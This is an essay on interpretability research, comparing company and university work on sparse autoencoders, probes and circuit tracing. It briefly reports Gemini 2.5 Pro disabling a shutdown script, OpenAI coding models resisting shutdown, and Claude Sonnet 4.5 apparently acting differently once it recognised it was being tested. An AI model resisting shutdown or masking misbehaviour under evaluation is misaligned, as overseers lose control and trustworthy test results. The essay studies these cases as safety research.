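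Fine-tuning on insecure code had made the model misaligned, and further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. A developer could apply that fix without knowing about the latent, though the latent might help them see that the model needed it.

### Models that are readable from the start

Later in 2025, an OpenAI team returned to training models to be readable from the start, an idea Anthropic had given up. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods, including those based on autoencoders, produce understandable explanations by hiding computations that nobody fully understands. Those explanations may therefore reflect the tool as well as the model.

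Gao and colleagues mainly limited the connections between neurons, whereas Anthropic had limited how many neurons were active. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then affect only a few others.

They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the model as they could without making the answers much worse. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than its equivalent in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The part that closed strings had 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the string.

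The researchers also used their explanations to predict mistakes. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues studied three tasks in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each. Their sparse models are very inefficient to train, and the team doubts that they will ever match frontier models. The team also hasn't kept models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To study an existing model, the team trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. Each bridge is itself a kind of sparse autoencoder, so this approach doesn't entirely replace sparse autoencoders.

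OpenAI released these models, so outsiders can work on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests one of them, along with another small sparse model and Pythia-70M. In the sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In spring 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly wanted to scale autoencoders to larger models and to understand autoencoders better. It published an update with small studies that it didn't yet consider good enough for a paper. In one, the team found that Anthropic's new method for reviving inactive latents did worse than the older method. A student would have struggled to get much credit for that result, although other people training autoencoders could use it immediately.

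Google DeepMind's interpretability team had deprioritised sparse autoencoders by March 2025, after they did poorly at detecting harmful requests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the start of December, the team said it had given up trying to work out everything a network does and would concentrate on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. It was disappointed by progress towards full understanding, including its own. Models had also become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly, while most existing tools struggled with such large models and long chains of reasoning.

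Neel Nanda, who leads the team, wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that he had learned little from the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve how well autoencoders reconstruct activations. The team learned more once it tried to apply them. Autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simple methods worked better when the researcher already knew which concept to detect or change.

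His favourite example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none. The model had apparently become better at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers computed the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. The team noted that autoencoders hadn't beaten this simple subtraction, even though one hope for autoencoders had been that they would find cleaner directions for steering.

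The team now advises researchers to pick a goal that matters for safety, then a "proxy task" that can be measured today and should track progress towards that goal. It recommends trying prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's reasoning before more elaborate methods. In open-ended exploration, the team aims for a sign of progress within about two weeks and otherwise moves on.

It followed this advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it seemed confused, because it had been told both to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, and they never needed to look at its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown,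 so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

Google DeepMind invited academics to work the same way, and pointed out that simple methods need less computing and engineering. But it prefers capable, realistic models, and wants a stronger justification for work on tiny ones such as GPT-2 small. A university group that follows the advice would spend less on methods but more on running the models. The group might also find that a better prompt was enough, a useful result but hard to present as a new method.

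### Objections and replies

Some critics thought the new approach would discourage important discoveries. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, so researchers who insist on a clear route to impact will miss the biggest breakthroughs. A defender replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. The team agreed that some people should keep doing basic science, but said its members disagreed about how many. It thinks researchers already favor basic science too much because they enjoy it.

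Another objection was that today's models might be poor substitutes for future ones. For example, a researcher can write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This works surprisingly well now, but a more capable model may detect it. The critic proposed building models with the abilities future ones might have. Nanda agreed that this could help test a specific prediction, but doubted that exploring such artificial models would reveal much about real ones.

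In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the sparse models defended the original goal of full understanding. He compares it to using a proper debugger on faulty software, rather than changing settings until the program seems to work. A fix that nobody understands may fail without warning when the next model is different. He also thinks progress is measurable, because every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests. That creates an incentive problem, since a more rigorous explanation of a familiar behaviour can look no more impressive than the old one. He proposes that the field value rigour more.

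A reply to that post questioned whether full understanding is possible. A large model contains far more detail than one person can hold in mind, and something elsewhere in the network could make even an answer to a narrow question wrong. Researchers would have to settle for good-enough explanations, and it is unclear how that differs from the pragmatic approach.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, argues that researchers who keep using interpretability tools shouldn't judge them only by performance on a chosen task. The worry is reasonable, because a probe that detects deception in a test may have learned something specific to the test, and a higher score wouldn't reveal that. Google DeepMind also warns that people can optimise a proxy task too hard, and suggests regularly checking how it differs from the real goal. The two sides mostly disagree about whether researchers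 will notice such differences in time.

Others thought the change hadn't gone far enough. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had already argued in May, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that years of work had produced little insight into how AI systems behave because the approach rested on a mistaken assumption. Hendrycks later thanked Nanda for changing course publicly and complained that the field had been too deferential to its leading figures.

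### How far to trust the stated reasons

A company's stated reasons are easier to trust when it gives them before acting. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it planned to test autoencoder features for monitoring and steering its frontier models, and it did so with GPT-4o in 2025. Amodei's interest in finding faults before release also fits the later system cards. Neither example proves that safety was the main motive, because a company would also want to find such faults to protect its reputation.

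Google DeepMind explained its change of direction mostly in hindsight, but its account is fairly believable because the team was criticising its own earlier work. The team said it had plenty of freedom and didn't need to prove its usefulness to Google. Outsiders can't check either claim, but the team's doubts about autoencoders are consistent with the results of experiments by university groups that had no connection with Google's business.

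Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and that a month later Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted interpretability would provide an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Both companies had plenty of computing and had read much the same research, so evidence alone doesn't explain their choices. They seem to have disagreed about how quickly the method would improve, or about which uses mattered.

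Individual researchers' views may also explain these choices better than company positions do. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* gives a personal opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's team. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda once hoped for the full understanding that he now considers out of reach. A few senior people changing their minds can redirect a company's research, much as a supervisor's interests can shape a university group's.

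Anthropic's use of autoencoders in 2026 is the best documented, while the direction at OpenAI and Google DeepMind is less clear. OpenAI moved away from ordinary autoencoders with its sparse models, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 at about the time it announced its change of approach. Google DeepMind's team still expected autoencoders to help when researchers don't know what they are looking for, so it may well have kept using them without studying the autoencoders themselves.

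### Which projects needed a company

Several of the companies' best-known projects needed a private model. Fewer needed enormous computing.

| Project | Private model needed? | Computing needed | What a university could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer model, 2023 | No | Under a GPU-day for the widest autoencoder | Nearly all of it |
| 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet | Yes | Very large | Train narrower autoencoders on open models |
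| 16 million latents on GPT-4 | Yes | Very large | Test the same design on GPT-2 small |
| "Toxic persona" in GPT-4o | Yes | Large, mainly for the autoencoder | Make the same comparison on an open model with a released autoencoder |
| OpenAI's sparse models | No | High for a model of their ability | Train small ones or study the released ones |
| Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Little beyond running the model | Subtract the same kind of direction in an open model |
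| Gemini and the shutdown script | Only access to its answers and reasoning | Little | Most of it |

The work on test awareness used one of the simplest methods in interpretability, subtracting one average activation from another. Academics have known how to do this for years, and had enough computing to do it on any model they could run. They couldn't have done it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because only Anthropic could edit that model's activations. They also had no way to learn before the release that Anthropic's tests had stopped working.

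Open models only partly make up for this. A university could fine-tune one on bad medical advice and look for a similar persona. The result would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the same thing had happened in GPT-4o, which OpenAI and its customers would most want to know.

The one-layer and sparse models are different because anyone with modest hardware could have done similar work. Amodei also thinks academics are well placed to study interpretability, since much of it resembles basic science and doesn't need huge computing resources. Universities may have lacked time, engineering skill or a reason to take the risk. A student who spent a year trying to build a readable model, and got a result like Anthropic's first attempt, would have little to show a hiring committee.

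### Who gets inside access

Anyone can pay to send messages to closed models, and independent researchers discovered emergent misalignment using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Neither kind of access lets a researcher read activations or train an autoencoder on them.

Companies can't look inside their rivals' closed models either, so when some of OpenAI's coding models resisted shutdown, Google DeepMind's researchers could only guess at the cause.

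Anthropic's system cards include some work by outside groups. The card for Claude Mythos Preview includes findings from Eleos AI Research, and the card for the later Mythos 5 includes a result on Gray Swan's test of how well a model resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Neither group is a university. A test like Gray Swan's measures only behaviour, so outsiders can design one without seeing any activations.

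Academics who want to study the inside of a closed model need its developer's cooperation. A developer may be wary of a university department, where students come and go and everyone expects to publish openly. Even if it agreed, it could influence what the academics studied and how much they revealed. The sparse models that OpenAI released avoid this problem, but they are far less capable than the models it sells.

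## Paired cases: similar questions at a university and at a company

University and company projects on autoencoders usually differ in both their questions and their budgets, so it is hard to tell what effect the setting had. Two pairs of projects asked similar questions and are easier to compare. In early 2025, researchers at MIT and Google DeepMind both tested whether autoencoders make better probes. A team led from Northeastern University in 2024 and one at Anthropic in 2025 both traced how latents in different parts of a model combine to produce an answer.

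### Probing 113 datasets at MIT

An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents might avoid learning them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels of MIT led the work, with co-authors Max Tegmark of MIT and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

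The team relied on released autoencoders, using Gemma Scope for its main tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama Scope to repeat the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, it recorded the latents' values at the last token of each text. It then calculated each latent's average over the "yes" examples, $\bar z_i^{+}$, and over the "no" examples, $\bar z_i^{-}$, and trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference,

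$$|\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}|.$$

The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including the usual linear probe.

With so many methods and tasks, some autoencoder probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. The team therefore imitated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. It picked the baseline that scored best on a separate validation set and recorded its score on the test set, then repeated the procedure with the autoencoder probes added to the options. Any improvement would show the benefit of having autoencoders available.

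The autoencoder probes gave no advantage. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, or by making one answer as rare as 5%. The procedure now chose autoencoder probes for up to 40 tasks, but on average they still didn't help. When the team corrupted up to half of the labels, it could no longer trust the validation set, so it compared one autoencoder probe directly with a linear probe and again found no advantage.

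Autoencoder probes also often did worse on eight tasks whose test examples differed from the training ones. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the team translated the test sentences into French. Guessing scores 0.5. The latent did not activate on the French phrase.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described tests on one task with a more obvious use, detecting when someone asks a chatbot for help causing harm. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and, like the MIT team, probed layer 20.

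They combined harmful requests from a safety benchmark with harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. They added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a chatbot into complying, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmful-looking prompts harmless that were not in the training data.

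The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected autoencoders to have an advantage.

They suspected that Gemma Scope's autoencoders had learned too little about conversations, so they trained new autoencoders entirely on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. The MIT team did not try this, although limited computing need not have prevented it. By the same calculation as for Gemma Scope, training an autoencoder with 131,000 latents at this layer takes about 1.4 A100-days per billion tokens.

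### Why the ordinary probes won

An autoencoder can lose information that a probe needs. The toy autoencoder with directions for French, law and sport converted a French legal text with the activation (−0.2, 1.6) into the latent values (0, 1.4, 0). An English legal text with the activation (−0.84, 1.12) gets exactly the same latent values, so no probe on the latents could tell which text is French. A linear probe on the activations could use the score

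$$x_1 + 0.75\,x_2,$$

which is 0 for the English text and 1 for the French one.

Smith and colleagues measured this kind of loss by training linear probes on Gemma Scope's reconstructions instead of the real activations. The score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They also suggested other reasons. Harmful intent may be a mixture of too many concepts for a few latents to represent. An autoencoder may also represent superficial cues as clearly as the real concept, so restricting a probe to latents wouldn't make it less likely to rely on those cues. They guessed that several of these problems contributed.

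The choice of baseline also mattered. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes did slightly better than ordinary ones at a biology-related task. They had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. When the MIT team did this on 60 of its datasets, autoencoder probes beat the baselines in 19.6% of cases, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when the team gave the baselines a better way to combine information from several tokens. The team could not test Anthropic's result directly because it didn't have the dataset.

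One reader of the MIT team's informal write-up argued that even a perfect autoencoder might lose to an ordinary probe. A model may not represent a concept such as logical entailment as a single feature at the chosen layer, or at any layer, but a probe can still combine many weakly related signals. Someone replied that using one layer for every task did somewhat favour the baselines, but doubted that it made a big difference. A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected similarly that the model's own concept might be close to "harmful intent" without matching the benchmark's definition, and that a good autoencoder would then find the model's version. This reader suggested testing whether latents predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses a request.

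These objections limit what we can conclude from the results about using autoencoders to understand a model. They matter less to someone who needs to detect harmful requests, because the linear probe needed little computing and was almost perfect.

### A conference paper and a list of snippets

The MIT study appeared at ICML, although its lead authors, Kantamneni and Engels, had hoped for a different result. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were discouraged when promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. An earlier post about the project had been more positive. They knew of only two previous papers reporting that autoencoders failed to help with practical tasks, so they were not following a trend of negative results.

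Smith and colleagues published their work as a list of short pieces that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". The post still contains two "TODO" notes where cross-references should be. Besides the probing results, it covers ways to train autoencoders on chat data, a change to the usual interpretability score and a new sparsity penalty.

The company's researchers took their new penalty no further, though a doctoral student would have had good reason to turn it into a paper. JumpReLU's usual penalty depends on how many latents are active on average, so it is the same for two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens as for one active on 20% and another that is never active. The researchers added a term based on the squares of these frequencies, which add up to 0.02 for the even split and 0.04 for the uneven one. This removed most of the latents that were active very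 often, with only a small loss in reconstruction. The researchers also listed reasons why it might not be a real improvement, including that they hadn't tried it on steering or probing.

Google DeepMind's team deprioritised basic research on autoencoders, though its members said that their own probing results alone would not have been enough reason. They also cited the MIT study, Stanford's AxBench and a study of removing dangerous knowledge from models, and worried that clear successes against good baselines were so rare. They recommended research on why autoencoders fail rather than further small gains in reconstruction, but did not call autoencoders useless.

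They had found one practical use for autoencoders themselves while building their dataset, when they noticed a latent that seemed to respond to question marks and realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this difference before the main tests, which probably helped the linear probe too. The MIT team also used autoencoders to find dataset problems, such as wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but later found that ordinary probes could reveal the same problems. Autoencoders mainly made the search easier, because Neuronpedia already had tools for inspecting latents.

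### Sparse feature circuits on a small model

A probe shows what information is present at one point in a model, but not how the model uses it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) looks for the latents responsible for a behaviour and the connections between them. The two main authors, Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller, were at Northeastern University. Can Rager was independent, and the others were at Northeastern, MIT and the Technion in Israel.

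The researchers first trained 19 autoencoders on Pythia-70M, one for the token embeddings and three for each of the six layers. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on about 2 billion tokens. For each activation, the researchers kept both the autoencoder's latents and the error, the part it failed to rebuild. These add up to the original activation, so the model's output stays the same.

The next step was to find out which latents mattered. The researchers used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured Pythia's preference for a plural verb as

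$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is}).$$

A latent's effect is the change in $m$ when it takes its value from the plural prompt while everything before it stays as it was for the singular one. Testing every latent separately would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects from slopes:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{plural}} - a_{\text{singular}}),$$

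where $a$ is the latent's value. For example, suppose a latent for plural nouns has a value of 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and the slope is 0.5. The estimated effect is 1.5, which multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by about 4.5. In practice, the researchers combined slopes from ten points between the two values to get a better estimate. They kept latents with large effects and used a similar calculation for the connections.

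On grammar tasks like this, fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of Pythia's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The researchers acknowledged that this comparison favors the autoencoders, because one error term can contain as many numbers as a whole activation. Removing the error terms from the activations passed between layers made the model perform much worse.

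Their most practical finding concerned a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. The researchers trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found 67 latents that explained its decisions, read examples of what activated each one, and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the person's profession. These are the results on a balanced set of biographies, where a classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the gender column:

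| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The method worked almost as well as training on balanced data, without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses. But Marks later accepted, in a comment on Google DeepMind's post, that a simple technique based on deleting tokens also did well. The task was therefore easier than he had expected, which made him less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still thought the method could help where nobody can collect data that separates the right cue from the wrong one.

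Training all 19 autoencoders would take about 18 hours on one A100 with efficient code, by the same arithmetic as for Gemma Scope. Marks and colleagues nevertheless listed the computing needed to train autoencoders as an obstacle to using their method, and as the main bottleneck for larger models. They expected other groups to release more autoencoders, so they concentrated on the circuits. A later version of the paper added Gemma 2 2B.

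### Attribution graphs on Claude

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which described a more elaborate way to trace circuits, using cross-layer transcoders instead of autoencoders. An ordinary transcoder imitates one of the model's MLPs, the parts that process each token separately. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. A single latent can then represent information that the model maintains over many layers, where ordinary transcoders might need a near-copy of that latent at each layer.

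For a given prompt, the researchers replaced the MLPs with the transcoder and added back its errors, so the output matched the original model's exactly. They also held fixed the model's choices about which earlier tokens to use. With these choices fixed, the contributions to each latent simply add up. Latent $s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to latent $t$, where $a_s$ is the value of latent $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If a Dallas latent has a value of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a Texas latent, it contributes 2. If everything else contributes 0.5, the Texas latent's score is 2.5, and four-fifths of it comes from Dallas.

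The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of latents and their contributions to one answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Removing the least influential parts typically left a tenth of the latents and other components and a five-hundredth of the connections, but lost about 20% of the explanation. The researchers then grouped similar latents by hand and tested the resulting explanation by changing those latents in the original model.

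*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, Dallas latents appeared to activate Texas latents, which combined with latents for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also included a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

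To test the Texas step, the researchers used a similar prompt about Oakland to find latents for California. They then suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude used an intermediate step, because nothing in the Dallas prompt mentioned California.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. The method can't explain why Claude uses information from one token rather than another, because it treats those choices as fixed. Marks and colleagues averaged over many grammar examples, so their explanation is less likely to depend on a single unusually favorable prompt.

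### The difference in cost

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much computing their method would need on open models. Training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, and training one with 5 million for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. On four A100s at 40% efficiency, the first run would take about nine days and the second more than five months. The runs take this long mainly because every latent needs separate connections to all later layers.

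Anthropic did not publish the computing time used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder, which had 15 times as many latents as the smaller Gemma example and trained on 16 times as many tokens. Even if Haiku had no more layers than Gemma 2 2B and its activation vectors were no longer, the training would take about 50,000 H100-hours, or nearly a year and a half on four H100s.

Computing therefore explains why a university would not have trained Anthropic's transcoder, and access explains why it could not have studied Claude, but together they don't explain the whole difference between the projects. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that ordinary transcoders, or even plain neurons, could also produce useful graphs, and that the core logic of their graphs was essentially the same as in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky and colleagues, 2024). Someone without access to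 Claude could have developed much of the method on a small open model.

Publication habits may explain more about the form of the work. Marks and colleagues included human ratings, several baselines, a practical application and an automatic search for thousands of circuits, all of which help to answer questions a reviewer is likely to ask. Anthropic published two very long web pages with interactive diagrams and many case studies. But Marks had his own reason for including an application, as he recalled choosing the project partly to find out what "cool applications were possible even with small amounts of mechanistic insight". That aim suits a conference paper, but it would also make sense for someone who wanted interpretability to be useful soon.

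### What others could reproduce

In May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of open models, two months after the original papers. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research. Users can also make and explore graphs on Neuronpedia without installing anything. In August, Lin's *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (2025) listed openly available cross-layer transcoders, code for training more, and graphs for Qwen3 4B.

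Many of the first replications came from companies and nonprofits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported joint results from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, but no university. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a case that researchers already understood, in which GPT-2 determines whether one number is greater than another. The results broadly supported cross-layer transcoders but included hints that the transcoders might divide a computation differently from the model.

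University researchers then added to the method. At Fudan University, the OpenMOSS team developed a version that also traces attention, which Anthropic had left unexplained, and Neuronpedia now hosts it. *CLT-Forge* (2026), supported by the Tübingen AI Center in Germany, provides software for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to images by training single-layer transcoders, which need less computing than cross-layer ones, on Gemma 3 4B.

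Researchers may not always need transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Anthropic's case studies using ordinary neurons, which avoids training transcoders. If this works for most behaviours, a lack of computing will matter much less for this kind of research. Researchers also have to group related latents, which Anthropic's team did by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate this grouping.

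Open models can also show which other models a company's finding applies to. Anthropic had found that Claude sometimes chose a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Michael Hanna and Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen, looks for such planning in open models. It counts a model as planning only if the model represents the planned word in advance and this representation affects what the model writes. Planning becomes more evident in larger models, so a group with only small models could easily miss it. Memory was limited here too, so the researchers restricted each graph to its 7,500 most influential latents.

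None of this lets outsiders check the result about Dallas in Claude itself.

### Shared people and ideas

The two probing studies were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both papers. The MIT students did their project in Nanda's MATS group, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes him as the main senior author, who provided direction throughout. He also suggested the check that showed ordinary probes could find the same dataset faults as autoencoders. Both teams used Gemma 2 9B, the same layer and Google DeepMind's own autoencoders, so a flaw in any of these could have affected both results, as could the researchers' shared views.

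The MIT team's tests on Llama make it less likely that the negative result comes from a flaw specific to Gemma. Other groups reached similar conclusions. AxBench, from Stanford, did so too, though it also used Gemma. Smith and colleagues cite work at Apollo Research in which linear probes did better at detecting deception. The negative result therefore doesn't depend entirely on Nanda's influence, although that may explain why researchers at MIT and Google DeepMind tested such similar things within weeks of each other.

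The circuit projects had different authors but were connected. Marks helped create a model with a hidden goal, and Ameisen and colleagues used that model as a case study. Marks and his co-author Yonatan Belinkov also commented on a draft of the Ameisen paper. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, supported Marks, Belinkov and David Bau, so the university project did not rely only on ordinary academic grants. Shared ideas and funders could have led both teams to study circuits even if their computing and publication incentives had been quite different.

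Two pairs are too few to show how often any of this happens. All four projects were finished and became well known, so the pairs also leave out abandoned and unpublished work. The probing comparison has no purely academic side. In the circuit comparison, Anthropic had a larger model, private access, more computing and an extra year of other people's research, and one pair isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

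Following individual researchers as they change jobs might separate these causes better. Hoagy Cunningham led the 2023 study of autoencoders on small Pythia models. Two years later, Cunningham was at Anthropic and co-authored the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The scale was far larger, but the aim of breaking a model's activity into understandable parts was much the same.
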